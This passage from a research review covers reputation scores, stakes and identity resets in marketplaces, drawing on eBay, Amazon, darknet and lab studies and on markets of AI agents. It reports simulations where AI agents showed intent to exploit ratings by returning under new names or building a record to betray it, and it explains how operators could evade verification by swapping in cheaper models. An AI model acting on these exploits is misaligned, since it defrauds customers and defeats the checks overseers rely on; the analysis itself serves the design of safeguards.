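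When Gatta and colleagues set *a* to 0.03 and added a stake of 0.3, betrayal was no longer profitable at any reputation level. Their formula suggests that a stake of about 0.08 would be enough. The one-period condition, which ignores future income, requires 0.61, so future income can replace most of the stake.

But the figure of 0.08 is probably too low for a real market, because it assumes frozen records, which keep a cheat who restarts a beginner forever. Gatta and colleagues also solved the model for records that move 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 20% of the way towards the latest evidence in each period. At 0.1%, the dividing line almost matched the formula, but the gap between them grew as records changed faster. Temptation also stopped rising steadily with reputation, first among agents with low scores.

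Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) warned in *Dissociative Identity* that an AI agent could build a record within hours by completing many small jobs, then exploit that record in one valuable job. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a simulation of markets with AI sellers, treats this as a separate weakness from returning under a new name. A cheat who can build a record that quickly and also return under a new name loses only a few hours' work with each restart.

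Customers could also limit what they entrust to any one agent. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer who decides to pay based on a reputation score alone may risk any amount, because the score sets no limit. In the numerical case above, a cap at 40% of the maximum business would keep every agent below the dividing line without a stake, but the best agents would lose more than half of their business.

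In Gatta and colleagues' model, customers decide how much business to entrust to an agent from its record alone, without considering that a good reputation makes cheating profitable. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) presents a more general model of sellers who build up reputations and then exploit them. Its buyers consider this temptation and trust a seller only if enough sellers with that reputation are likely to deliver. Real customers might therefore entrust less to a highly rated agent than Gatta and colleagues assumed, which would reduce both what the agent could take by cheating and the value of a good reputation.

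### Keeping a damaged name

An operator is sometimes better off keeping an agent's name after a betrayal. Suppose an agent has a score and a depth of 0.9 each, its record moves 10% of the way towards the latest evidence, and it gets a rating of zero for the betrayal. Its score falls to 0.81 but its depth hardly changes. Under the paper's assumptions, its business then falls only from 0.90 to about 0.86, while a new agent would get 0.01.

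Gatta and colleagues proved that, for a given value of future business, betrayal is at least as attractive to an operator who can keep a damaged record that is still better than a newcomer's as it is to one who must start again. In their numerical results, fewer agents generally had a reason to cheat when the operator had to start again. A platform that only adds a bad rating to a long list of good ones may therefore punish less than one that closes the account.

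Someone free to switch accounts will abandon an account only when it is worth less than a new one minus the cost of starting over. Past that point, raising the cost of starting over increases the punishment, but a worse record doesn't, because the person can leave it behind.

### What stakes cost honest operators

Posting a stake costs the operator something even if all of it is returned, because the money could have been used elsewhere in the meantime. In the first example, tying up a stake of 0.46 costs about 0.009 per period, or 18% of the fee income. Tying up the stake of 0.15 costs about 6%.

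Stakes may also make honest work worse. Gatta and colleagues proved that an agent that is always honest never puts in more effort when the required stake rises, and may put in less. Good work improves the agent's reputation and brings in more customers, but the operator must tie up more money to serve them. They therefore recommended the smallest stake that prevents betrayal.

A stake can even make a good reputation more tempting to exploit. If β is 0.95 and a is 0.075, keeping one unit staked permanently costs an honest operator 1.5 units in present value, while a cheat loses the unit once. Gatta and colleagues confirmed the effect numerically by comparing this case with one where a is 0.025. With frozen records, the effect did not increase the number of agents for whom betrayal was profitable. They left open what happens when stakes are so expensive that honest business stops being profitable,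 and suggested paying interest on stakes or accepting assets with few other uses as stakes.

Small operators may not be able to afford a stake. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for markets of AI agents, would let them pool their stakes. If one misbehaves, it bears most of the loss and the others share the rest in fixed proportions. A careless pool manager could admit unreliable agents and increase everyone's losses. Pooling also weakens the deterrent a little, because the offender no longer risks the full amount.

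### Whether anyone notices the betrayal

The calculations so far assume that every betrayal costs the operator the stake. If only a share d of betrayals are penalized, the term 1 − a in the one-period condition becomes d − a. With free restarts, the stake required in the first example rises from 0.46 of the business to 0.94 if half are penalized, and to 5.6 if one in ten is. If the share is 2% or less, no stake is large enough, because tying up the money costs an honest operator at least as much as a cheat expects to lose.

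Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a working system of this kind in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. An operator deposits money and promises that its agent will follow a precise rule, such as emailing only the people on a list. Software records the agent's actions and regularly sends the customer a signed digital fingerprint of the record, so the operator can't secretly change the record later. A customer who suspects a violation pays a deposit and files a claim. An independent verifier checks the record against the rule. If the operator does not produce a record that matches the fingerprints within three days, the customer wins.

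On three sets of test tasks for agents, the system detected 63.6% of the runs in which the agent had broken a rule. Many of the misses occurred because the customer had given or refused permission in ordinary conversation, which the software could not check. When Hua and colleagues had the agents log permissions and other important details in a fixed format, detection rose to 79.8%. The system wrongly flagged 6.7% of blameless runs with the original records and 7.4% with the improved ones.

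False alarms can be expensive for honest operators. Suppose that in the first example each period is one run and every alarm, true or false, costs the whole stake. With the original detection rates, the stake needed to deter cheats is 0.82 of the business. An honest operator would then lose about 0.07 per period to false alarms and tied-up money, more than the fee of 0.05. The improved records reduce the loss to 0.06, still more than the fee. These assumptions are harsher than the actual system, in which somebody has to file a claim and the operator pays a fixed sum for each violation, but the example shows why a stake needs accurate verdicts as well as frequent ones.

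The system also covers only rules that a program can check. Hua and colleagues contrasted a ban on paying a particular account number, which is easy to verify, with a ban on paying people the customer dislikes, which needs interpretation. Many rules against misuse are closer to the second, since the same message can be a scam or a joke depending on who receives it.

### Rare checks and partial penalties

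Some services pay outside operators to run AI models for customers. An operator might promise a large model and secretly use a cheaper one. To discourage this, the service re-runs a random sample of requests and seizes part of the operator's stake if the answers don't match.

According to *EigenAI* (2026), which describes one such service, cheating loses money at any reasonable probability of a challenge, but that depends on the size of the stake. By the paper's formula, if 1% of requests face a challenge, cheating loses money only if the operator stands to lose more than 99 times the gain from cheating once.

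Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, found a further problem when the service seizes only part of the stake. Under the usual test, the chance of a check times the share seized times the stake must be at least as large as the saving from cheating. If the chance of a check is 1% and 20% of the stake is seized, the stake must be at least 500 times the saving.

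But each penalty leaves a smaller stake for the next one, while the saving from the cheaper model stays the same, so an operator who cheats constantly has less and less to lose. If the operator values the next period at 95% of this one, the initial stake has to be 519 times the saving. At 99% it has to be 599 times, and the requirement grows without limit as the operator becomes more patient. Patience made honesty more attractive in Gatta and colleagues' model, but it has the opposite effect here because Shang and colleagues assumed that a cheat who gets caught can carry on under the same name and earn the same fees.

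Shang and colleagues estimated that constant cheating would earn between 1.5% and 8% more than honesty at three existing services, all of which passed the usual test. Seizing the whole stake at the first offence would remove this advantage, but an honest operator would then lose its whole stake to a false alarm. They instead proposed checking operators at a rate based on their history, setting penalties according to their reputation, and releasing stakes gradually. In their simulations, this cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

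### Who holds the money

A stake deters misconduct only if someone can confiscate it, and that person may also be dishonest. EigenAI leaves disputed cases to a committee, which re-runs the request and decides by at least a two-thirds majority. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that agents deposit a bond before high-consequence tasks and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. This proposal would cover more misconduct than Hua and colleagues' system, but it would also leave more room for mistakes because negligence is a matter of judgement.

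Evolution, a market for illegal goods on the darknet, a hidden part of the internet, shows the risk that whoever holds the deposits will steal them. It was the largest market of its kind and had a reputation for stability and professionalism. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) reports that its administrators took the site offline and kept the money in users' accounts, and that payments held for unfinished sales were also frozen. Traders seem to have taken two or three days to realise this. Gatta and colleagues' model predicts that some highly trusted agents will act as the administrators did, exploiting their reputation when they can take a great deal of other people's money.

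Hu and colleagues doubted that reputation could work for AI agents. An operator can replace the model, instructions or tools behind a name, so an old record may describe software that no longer runs. They also argued that an agent does not experience a penalty as a person does. This second objection matters less for stakes, because the operator owns the money and can respond to its loss. Hu and colleagues accepted that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, but said that economic regulation would then have replaced reputation. They are right in the one-period example, where the stake has to provide the whole deterrent when restarting is free.

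### When the loot is not the customers' money

In Gatta and colleagues' model, the operator steals only what customers have entrusted to the agent. An agent without a record has no business, so its operator has nothing to steal and its stake can safely start near zero. With a 46% stake, a new agent with 1% of the maximum business would deposit less than 0.5% of that maximum. That would hardly deter someone who opened an account to write scam messages, which takes no reputation. To deter that person, a platform would need a flat deposit based on what the scam could earn, and every honest beginner would have to deposit the same sum before earning anything.

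## Laboratory and field experiments on ratings and new identities

In Friedman and Resnick's model, established players treat newcomers just badly enough to make a fresh start pointless. Nobody sets that level in a real market, so buyers may treat newcomers too well or too badly. Sales records rarely show which, because a cheat who returns under a new name looks like any other newcomer. Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling who sees a trader's record and who can erase it.

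### What a public record adds

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, had 144 students at Penn State University play a trading game for money. Buyer and seller start with 35 cents each. The buyer can spend the 35 cents on an item worth 50 cents to the buyer, which costs the seller 20 cents to supply. If the seller ships it, both end up with 50 cents. If the seller keeps the money without shipping, the seller has 70 cents and the buyer has none. The buyer therefore gains on average only if the chance of delivery is above 70%.

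Each student played 30 rounds in one of three markets, 15 as a buyer and 15 as a seller. In the first market, buyers met strangers and knew nothing about them. In the second, buyers also met strangers but saw each seller's full shipping record. In the third, the same two students traded with each other throughout. The buying and shipping rates below come from a companion paper, *Trust among Internet Traders* (2004), and the last column is the product of the two.

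| Market | Buyers who bought | Sellers who shipped after a purchase | Possible trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers without records | 37% | 39% | 14% |
| Strangers with records | 56% | 73% | 41% |
| Fixed partners | 83% | 87% | 72% |

The number of completed trades nearly tripled when buyers could see the seller's record. Buyers bought about 65% of the time from sellers who had shipped their last order and 33% of the time from those who had not, which gave sellers a reason to ship.

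Fixed partners still did much better, although buyers in both markets had accurate information about the seller. Part of the reason is that someone has to risk buying from a new seller before anyone can know whether that seller is honest, and among strangers it is later buyers who benefit. Buyers who tried a seller without a record ended up with 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents they could have kept by not buying. Those who bought from a seller who had shipped the last order ended up with 40 cents.

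Cheating also hurt honest sellers, because buyers who lost money to one seller became less willing to buy from others. A new name for the cheating seller would not reverse this effect.

Sellers in this experiment could not change their names. Bolton and colleagues expected newcomers to be even less trustworthy on real sites, where an apparent newcomer may be someone who cheated under an earlier name.

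### What an established name is worth on eBay

At least 15 studies before *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) had compared eBay sellers' ratings with their sales, with conflicting results. One difficulty is that highly rated sellers may also write better descriptions or stock better goods. The 2006 study avoided this by having one dealer sell under several names.

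The dealer, John Swanson, co-wrote the paper. He sold vintage postcards and had positive ratings from more than 2,000 buyers and one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and, over twelve weeks, listed 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. One lot in each pair, chosen at random, went under his established name and the other under a new one. The paired lots had the same starting price and shipping terms but appeared in different weeks, and their pages looked different enough that buyers would not suspect they came from the same seller.

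Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his established name and 56% under the new ones. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 19%. Some of the premium may also have come from old customers who remembered Swanson. Counted lot by lot, people who had rated him before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on the established account's lots and 11% of those on the new accounts' lots.

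An 8% discount does little to deter sellers from cheating and then opening a new account. A seller who took $15 for a lot and sent nothing would need to make about a dozen sales at the lower price to lose the $15 gained. The discount may last longer than that, since it did not measurably shrink as the new accounts collected their first positive ratings. But a seller who cheated several buyers before switching accounts could still profit.

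The researchers also tested how negative ratings affect a new seller's sales. They bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the item was not as described or in worse condition. Swanson then listed another 35 matched pairs. The accounts with clean records sold 16 lots and those with negative ratings sold 14. The accounts with negative ratings did better in 11 pairs and the clean accounts did better in nine.

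Such a small sample could easily miss a modest effect. The complaints were also vague and came from accounts with no ratings of their own, which may have made buyers suspicious of them. But Resnick and colleagues thought most buyers hadn't seen the complaints. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and shoppers had to click through to find them.

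Buyers who didn't click missed a useful warning. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier neutral or negative rating. If buyers overlook such ratings, a new seller who gets one has little reason to start over with a new account.

### When sellers can erase their record

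In *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, Wibral (2014) set up two markets that differed only in whether sellers could erase their ratings and start over.

In each round, a buyer and a seller start with 10 points each. The buyer sends the seller any number of those points, and the experimenter triples them. The seller then returns as many as he likes. If the buyer sends all 10 and the seller returns half of the resulting 30, the buyer gets 15 back, a return of 50%. The amount sent measures the buyer's trust, and the buyer's return measures the seller's honesty. The buyer must then rate the seller as good, neutral or bad. Later buyers see how many ratings of each kind the seller has, and the most recent one.

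Wibral ran 24 sessions of 20 rounds with 288 students at the University of Bonn. In eight sessions, sellers kept their ratings throughout. In another eight, sellers could erase their ratings free of charge before each round, and buyers then saw the label "New player". The other eight sessions had no ratings. Some students joined only in round 4, 8 or 13 and carried the same label, so buyers could not tell a newcomer from a seller who had cheated and then erased their ratings.

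| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points sent by the buyer, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyer's average return | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Buyer's earnings per round | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Seller's earnings per round | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

When sellers could erase their ratings, they kept everything in 15.3% of trades, compared with 8.8% when they couldn't. Buyers also trusted them less, refusing to send anything in 15% of rounds instead of 8%. Sellers as a group earned about the same in both markets, so buyers bore the whole loss.

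Each market had only eight sessions, so the results could be due to chance. In tests on session averages, differences this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time for the amount sent and 6% for the return. The averages also suggest that erasable ratings are better than none, but the evidence for this is even weaker.

Buyers did become wary of newcomers, as the theory of dues predicts. They sent new sellers 4.88 points on average, compared with 7.38 when ratings were permanent. After the opening round, 90% of the sellers with the "New player" label had erased their ratings, and buyers lost 10% on what they sent them. Buyers earned a 40% return from real beginners, but were just as wary of them.

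The buyers were not wary enough, however. In theory, resets stop when newcomers get no better treatment than known cheats. Wibral's buyers treated them noticeably better:

| Seller's record | Points sent by the buyer |
|---|---|
| One more bad rating than good | 3.29 |
| New player | 4.88 |
| Equal numbers of good and bad | 4.89 |
| One more good rating than bad | 6.79 |

A seller with one more bad rating than good could therefore expect about 50% more after erasing the record. Most sellers seem to have understood this, since 86% of those in that position erased theirs. Overall, sellers erased their ratings in 28% of the rounds in which they could.

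Buyers lost money on new sellers on average and would have done better to send them nothing. Wibral suggested that buyers may have been reluctant to treat strangers so harshly. Buyers also could not know that nine in ten sellers who appeared new were not. If they had known and sent nothing, the real beginners could never have earned a good rating.

Sellers fell roughly into two groups. Some erased their ratings at most once and treated buyers well, while others erased them repeatedly and returned little. Some of the cheats kept their ratings for several rounds before erasing them, and their buyers typically made a profit in the early rounds and a loss in the last.

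With erasable ratings, sellers who cheated also earned more. Those who received more bad ratings than good over the session earned 20.74 points per round, about 13% more than the 18.39 earned by those with mostly good ratings. With permanent ratings, the two groups earned 19.75 and 19.22, a difference that could easily be chance.

Wibral repeated the comparison using Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels's game, with 48 students in each market. Buyers saw what sellers had actually done instead of how earlier buyers had rated them. Letting sellers erase this history cut purchases from 81% to 67% and shipping from 88% to 69%, just below the 70% shipping rate at which buying breaks even. Buyers bought from newcomers 96% of the time when records were permanent and 52% of the time when sellers could erase them. Since the histories were accurate, unreliable ratings cannot explain the result.

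The design favoured cheats in some ways. A reset took no time and cost nothing, while a new account on a real site may involve fees or checks. Buyers also could not choose among sellers, so honest sellers had no chance to win customers from dishonest ones. Wibral suggested testing whether such competition would make ratings more effective.

### Ratings that invite revenge

A record is also of little use if customers are afraid to complain. Sellers on eBay could once retaliate against a buyer who gave them a bad rating by giving the buyer one too. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2010), in *Engineering Trust*, the working-paper version of a 2013 article, looked for signs of such retaliation in about 700,000 transactions from seven countries.

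About 70% of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Much of the difference was harmless politeness, with each side thanking the other. But when both sides complained, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases, often soon after the buyer. When only the buyer complained, the buyer had usually waited until the seller had left a positive rating and could no longer retaliate.

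Bolton and his co-authors then tested two remedies on 192 students in Cologne. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item and the seller chose what quality to deliver, from 0% to 100%. One group used a copy of eBay's system, in which either side could wait for the other's rating and respond to it. A second group rated without seeing the other side's rating. A third used eBay's system, but buyers could also give the seller a separate one-to-five score, which the seller did not see before rating the buyer.

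Both remedies made buyers more critical of mediocre goods. With eBay's system, the students achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. The separate score increased those gains by 27%. Hiding the ratings increased them by 16%, but that increase could have been due to chance. Hiding the ratings also made people less willing to rate. The share who did so fell from about 80% to 68% among buyers and from about 60% to 34% among sellers. eBay chose the separate score and introduced a version of it in spring 2007.

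Bolton and colleagues did not let sellers start again under a new name. If they had, the more candid ratings might have encouraged sellers to do so, because sellers have more bad feedback to escape when buyers feel free to complain.

### AI agents as traders

Researchers have also run market experiments with AI agents in place of students. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* looked for signs that AI agents intended to exploit five weaknesses of a rating system without being told to. In markets where ratings were the only safeguard, the detection rate for intent to return under a new identity was 63%, the second highest of the five. The rate was 23% for intent to exploit differences in the value of transactions and 16% for intent to exploit delays in the rating system.

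This suggests that AI agents can think of a reset without help. But the probes measured intentions, and an agent that considers a reset may not carry one out. Wibral recorded actual resets and what sellers earned from them.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used a design closer to Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels's. Four AI agents playing experts competed for four AI customers, in some cases over 16 rounds. In one version, each expert kept the same label, so customers could remember how it had treated them. In the other, the labels changed at random after every round. The comparison can measure the value of being recognisable, but in the second version honest experts lose their records too, whereas in Wibral's market the sellers with bad records were the most eager to start over.

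### Students and determined misusers

Wibral's markets differed only in whether sellers could erase their ratings, so he could attribute the difference in results to that. Working marketplaces rarely allow such a comparison, because it requires two otherwise identical markets, one with resets and one without, and a way to recognise sellers who have changed their names.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI platforms. Wibral's students earned €12.35 on average for about an hour, and a seller in the Penn State game gained 20 cents by not shipping. Someone who is honest when 20 cents are at stake may not be when the sum is $20,000. But resets were free in Wibral's market, which made them more attractive than they would be on a site that charges for new accounts or checks them. These differences have opposite effects, and the experiments do not show which matters more.

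The participants were also student volunteers, and some were honest even when they had nothing to gain from it. In the last round of Wibral's experiment, when ratings no longer mattered, 11 of the 34 sellers who received points still gave the buyer a return of at least 50%. Few people who open accounts to run scams are likely to be this honest.

In the Penn State market with shipping records, trade held up until the last two rounds and then collapsed, because sellers had almost no future sales to protect. Someone who opens an account for a single fraud is in that position from the start, so the final rounds are probably the best guide to how such people behave.

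Like the game theorists' models, the experiments with students also left out third-party harm, since only the buyer could lose by a seller's dishonesty.

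## What the records of working marketplaces show

Unlike Wibral, economists who study working marketplaces seldom know who is behind a new account, but they can follow people who sell for real money, over months or years rather than an hour.

Ratings can improve a market by deterrence, where sellers behave better for fear of a bad record, or by sorting, where trade moves from bad sellers to good ones because buyers choose more carefully or bad sellers give up. Economists call the underlying problems moral hazard and adverse selection, respectively. Driving out a bad seller achieves little if the same person returns with a new account the next week, but deterrence can survive if newcomers do badly enough that sellers want to keep their existing accounts.

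### After the first negative rating

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, compiled the histories of individual eBay sellers and examined how sales changed after each seller's first negative rating. On average, a seller's sales grew by 5% a week before that rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. If those rates held for ten weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would rise to 163 without the negative rating and fall to 43 with it.

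The rating probably caused only part of this change. A seller who is losing interest may post parcels late and get complaints, but would have sold less even without the complaints. Researchers who planted complaints on a postcard dealer's new accounts found no measurable loss of sales, though probably few buyers saw the complaints.

Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers may take less care once they have a bad rating, or buyers may be more willing to complain about a seller who has a complaint on record. Either way, a seller who already has a few bad ratings loses little from another and has less reason to keep the same name.

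Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. The complaints may have driven them out, or some sellers may have decided to leave first and then neglected or cheated their last customers, as the students in the Penn State market did when the final rounds approached. In the second case, ratings would do little to deter any seller who is about to quit, even one with an excellent record.

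### Why nearly every score is close to perfect

Ratings on eBay are very positive partly because buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) credits this finding to earlier work by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis.

A buyer's silence is therefore a mild warning about the seller. Suppose two sellers each made 100 sales with no complaints, but 70 buyers praised one and 40 praised the other. Both would have a perfect score on eBay, because its percentage ignores buyers who leave no feedback. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, instead divided each seller's positive ratings by their total sales, which gives 70% and 40% here.

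They then tested the measure on eBay by ranking sellers who did well on it higher in the search results for a random group of shoppers. Those shoppers were more likely to buy on eBay again. The gain came from sorting, since only the sellers' positions on the page had changed. The result also gave eBay a commercial reason to care about bad sellers, because a disappointed buyer may blame the whole site and stop using it.

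eBay now adds automatic positive ratings when buyers leave no feedback. This hides some of this information from shoppers, though eBay can still see which buyers stayed silent.

Missing complaints also make it hard to spot a bad seller early. Suppose a seller disappoints one buyer in 20, and one in five of those buyers leaves a negative rating. The seller then gets one negative rating per 100 sales on average, and has a 61% chance of reaching 50 sales without one. Hui, Klein and Stahl noted that it was unclear how many sales it takes for ratings to reveal what kind of seller someone is. That number matters because a cheat who changes names before reaching it can always look like an ordinary beginner.

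### When buyers could complain more freely

In May 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers retaliate against buyers with negative ratings, which allowed economists to study the effects of more honest ratings.

In *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Anonymous Markets*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2013) followed a large sample of sellers through the change. Sellers with poor ratings did not leave at a higher rate than before. In the version published three years later, Klein and colleagues concluded that the market had improved mainly because existing sellers behaved better. They argued that more bad sellers should have left if more accurate ratings had worked by driving them out.

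Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined the same change and also found that marketplace quality improved. They estimated that deterrence and sorting each accounted for at least about 23% of the improvement. Sorting doesn't require any sellers to leave, because buyers can shift their purchases to better sellers while the worse ones keep their accounts and sell less.

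Klein and colleagues' result is also indirect evidence about how often sellers replace their accounts to escape bad ratings. If many badly rated sellers had responded to the franker ratings by abandoning their accounts and opening new ones, departures among them should have risen. Departures didn't rise, so most of these sellers apparently preferred to keep their accounts. But these sellers had established businesses to protect, and someone who opens an account to commit one fraud would hardly show up in the comparison.

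### What refund guarantees add

eBay later promised buyers their money back if something went wrong with a purchase. According to *Reputation and Regulations* (2016), this guarantee reduced the extra amount that buyers paid to sellers with eBay's badge for good service. Buyers had less to lose from an unproven seller, so the badge mattered less to them. Sellers also provided better quality, and low-quality sellers left the site at a higher rate. The guarantee thus helped with both deterrence and sorting.

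It may have affected resets in two opposite ways. A seller who has to refund cheated buyers gains less from cheating, and so has less reason to do it under any name. But the premium for a badge is part of what a seller gives up by starting again, so a smaller premium means less to lose. The higher exit rate doesn't show whether resets rose or fell, because a closed account looks the same whether its owner has stopped selling or come back under another name.

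Guarantees can also backfire. Cai, Jin, Liu and Zhou (2013) modelled a marketplace that protects buyers to make them more trusting. Trusting buyers attract dishonest sellers as well as honest ones, so the protection can draw in more cheats and encourage them to cheat more often. In transaction data from the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay, stronger protection led to less favourable evaluations, as the model predicted.

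A guarantee should work better if the seller has to pay for the refund. If the marketplace pays instead, or covers only part of the loss, buyers may become less careful while cheating sellers are no worse off. eBay and Eachnet may also have differed because Eachnet was still new and had fewer sellers with long records.

### Five stars in exchange for a refund

Sellers can also improve their record by paying for good reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers refunded the price of a product in return for a five-star review. Between March and October 2020, it found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day. That comes to about 13,000 requests a day in total, though some sellers posted in several groups and are counted more than once.

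Researchers identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews and tracked them on Amazon. Most were neither new nor badly rated. When the researchers first found them, the products had an average rating of 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and half had been on sale for more than five months.

Bought reviews are cheap because the seller gets back most of the price that it refunds. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. One review costs the seller about $19, made up of the $15 product and just over $4 in sales tax, payment fees and Amazon's 8% commission. An ordinary sale earns $8 after commission, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. In general, the number of extra sales needed is

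(1.175 − λ)/(λ − 0.08),

where λ is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. A better product that costs $20 to make but also sells for $25 needs 8.1 extra sales. Buying reviews is therefore more profitable for the seller of the cheaper, shoddier product, provided that each review attracts as many customers.

After sellers began buying reviews, their products received about twice as many new reviews per week. The average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Ratings began to fall back after about two weeks. Sales fell once sellers stopped buying reviews, but the products' improved position in Amazon's search results had declined very little two months later.

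Many sellers who bought reviews also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the reviews might not have caused the extra sales. To separate these effects, a study by He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. The deletion affected 74 products whose sellers had just started buying reviews, or were about to, and who therefore got little or nothing for their money. The study compared these with similar products whose sellers had bought reviews at other times. Amazon ranks products by sales, and a lower number means higher sales. The rank number rose by about 22% for the 74 products and fell by about 16% for the others, which suggests that bought reviews do increase sales.

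Amazon deleted about 43% of all reviews on the 1,500 products. It seems to have chosen them fairly well, since the deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars and the remaining ones 4.24. But the median delay before deletion was 53 days, while half of the sellers had finished recruiting reviewers within six days. By the time Amazon acted, many sellers had already made the extra sales. A seller who plans to abandon the account has even less reason to worry about such a late penalty.

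A study by He and colleagues found little support for some economists' argument that bought reviews could be harmless or even useful because they might help a good seller without a record get started and then earn real praise. After the buying stopped, average ratings fell below their starting level and the share of one-star reviews rose. Products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when the buying began did worst. Two months after it ended, more than 20% of their new ratings had one star. The bought reviews had steered customers towards products they disliked, which made the marketplace worse at sorting good products from bad.

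Bought reviews could also let someone avoid most of the disadvantages newcomers face, which are meant to discourage people from starting over with new accounts. At $19 each, 50 reviews cost less than $1,000, and someone returning after a suspension could buy them as easily as a genuine newcomer. But few sellers in the study bought reviews from the start. Only 17 of the 1,500 products appeared in the Facebook groups during their first week on Amazon, so there is no sign that most of these sellers were rebuilding a lost record.

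Limiting each person to one account would not stop this trade, because the reviewers were separate people with their own accounts, unlike in a Sybil attack, where one person pretends to be many customers. The reviewers had really bought the product and sold only their opinions of it.

### Good service in an illegal market

Customers who rate a seller honestly reward the seller for giving them what they wanted. That is usually a lawful product that works and arrives on time, but on a darknet market it may be an illegal drug such as heroin.

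Drug buyers on these sites need reputation even more than eBay's customers do. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie point out in *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade* that these buyers cannot inspect the goods before paying. They also cannot sue a seller who sends nothing.

Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, used transactions from one such market to study how buyers' ratings affected sellers' business. Sellers with a better rating history charged higher prices and sold their goods faster than those with a poor history or none, according to a summary by NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute. This gave anonymous criminals a reason to deal honestly. The researchers concluded that a market can be orderly without legal institutions or social ties between the traders.

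*Reputation in the Internet Black Market* reached a similar conclusion from cannabis listings on another darknet market, Silk Road, between November 2013 and October 2014. It described reputation as sufficient to make trade possible. That may give ratings too much credit, because some darknet markets, including Evolution, also held the buyer's payment until the sale was complete. Higher prices for well-rated sellers show that a good record was valuable, but not how often sellers cheated.

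As on eBay, ratings in these markets helped customers find reliable sellers and gave sellers a reason to stay reliable. They did nothing to discourage the sale of drugs, and probably encouraged it by making purchases less risky. People harmed by the trade, such as a buyer's family or the victim of a burglary committed to pay for drugs, could not leave ratings. If customers rated programs that write scam messages, the programs that fooled the most people would presumably get the best scores.

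### Sellers who come back

Few studies have directly measured how often suspended sellers return. The studies of eBay and Amazon followed accounts or products, so they could not count people who came back under another name. In a 2004 working paper, Cabral and Hortacsu found evidence that sellers with worse records are more likely to leave. They wrote that these sellers may return under a new identity, but their data did not show whether any did.

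The closest thing to a measurement of what happens when sellers lose their reputation comes from the marketplace Evolution, whose drug sellers lost their accounts and ratings when it disappeared. *Dealing with Uncertainty* followed those who opened new accounts elsewhere, matching them by the encryption keys they used to communicate with customers. Their prices dropped by up to 9% on average, and both prices and ratings recovered after about three months. A 1% better rating raised a seller's price by an estimated 1%.

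This is close to the 8% discount that eBay buyers demanded from the postcard dealer's new accounts, and it makes starting over with a new account look cheap. If the gap began at 9% and closed steadily over 13 weeks, and the seller sold as much as before, the seller would lose about 59% of one week's revenue in total, or roughly four days' takings. A seller who kept the payments for one week's orders and sent nothing would gain more than that.

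A seller who returns under a new identity after cheating people would probably lose more than these sellers did. Many buyers knew that a large market had just closed, so they had an innocent explanation for a seller without ratings. Regular customers could also have recognised these sellers by their encryption keys and kept buying, but a returning cheat has to do without those customers. The estimate also leaves out sales that a new seller never makes, and Przepiorka and colleagues found that unrated sellers sold more slowly.

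The Facebook groups that traded in Amazon reviews are a cruder example of a comeback. Sherry He and colleagues observed that Facebook deleted these groups from time to time and that they quickly reappeared. A group can return without losing much if its members still want what it offers. But the groups had no ratings of their own to lose, so they are weak evidence about sellers who have them.

Resets are hard to observe. A successful one appears in the site's public records as one account closing and another opening, which also happens when one owner retires and a beginner joins.

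Marketplaces can recognise a returning seller more easily than outside researchers can, because they hold bank details and addresses, and some laws now require them to verify their larger sellers' identities. But a count of the returning sellers eBay caught would leave out those who hid their link to an earlier account. The count could also rise either because more sellers were returning or because eBay had become better at finding them. To tell which, a researcher would need an independent way of recognising the same person, such as the encryption keys in the drug markets.

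## How misuse of an AI model differs from a bad sale

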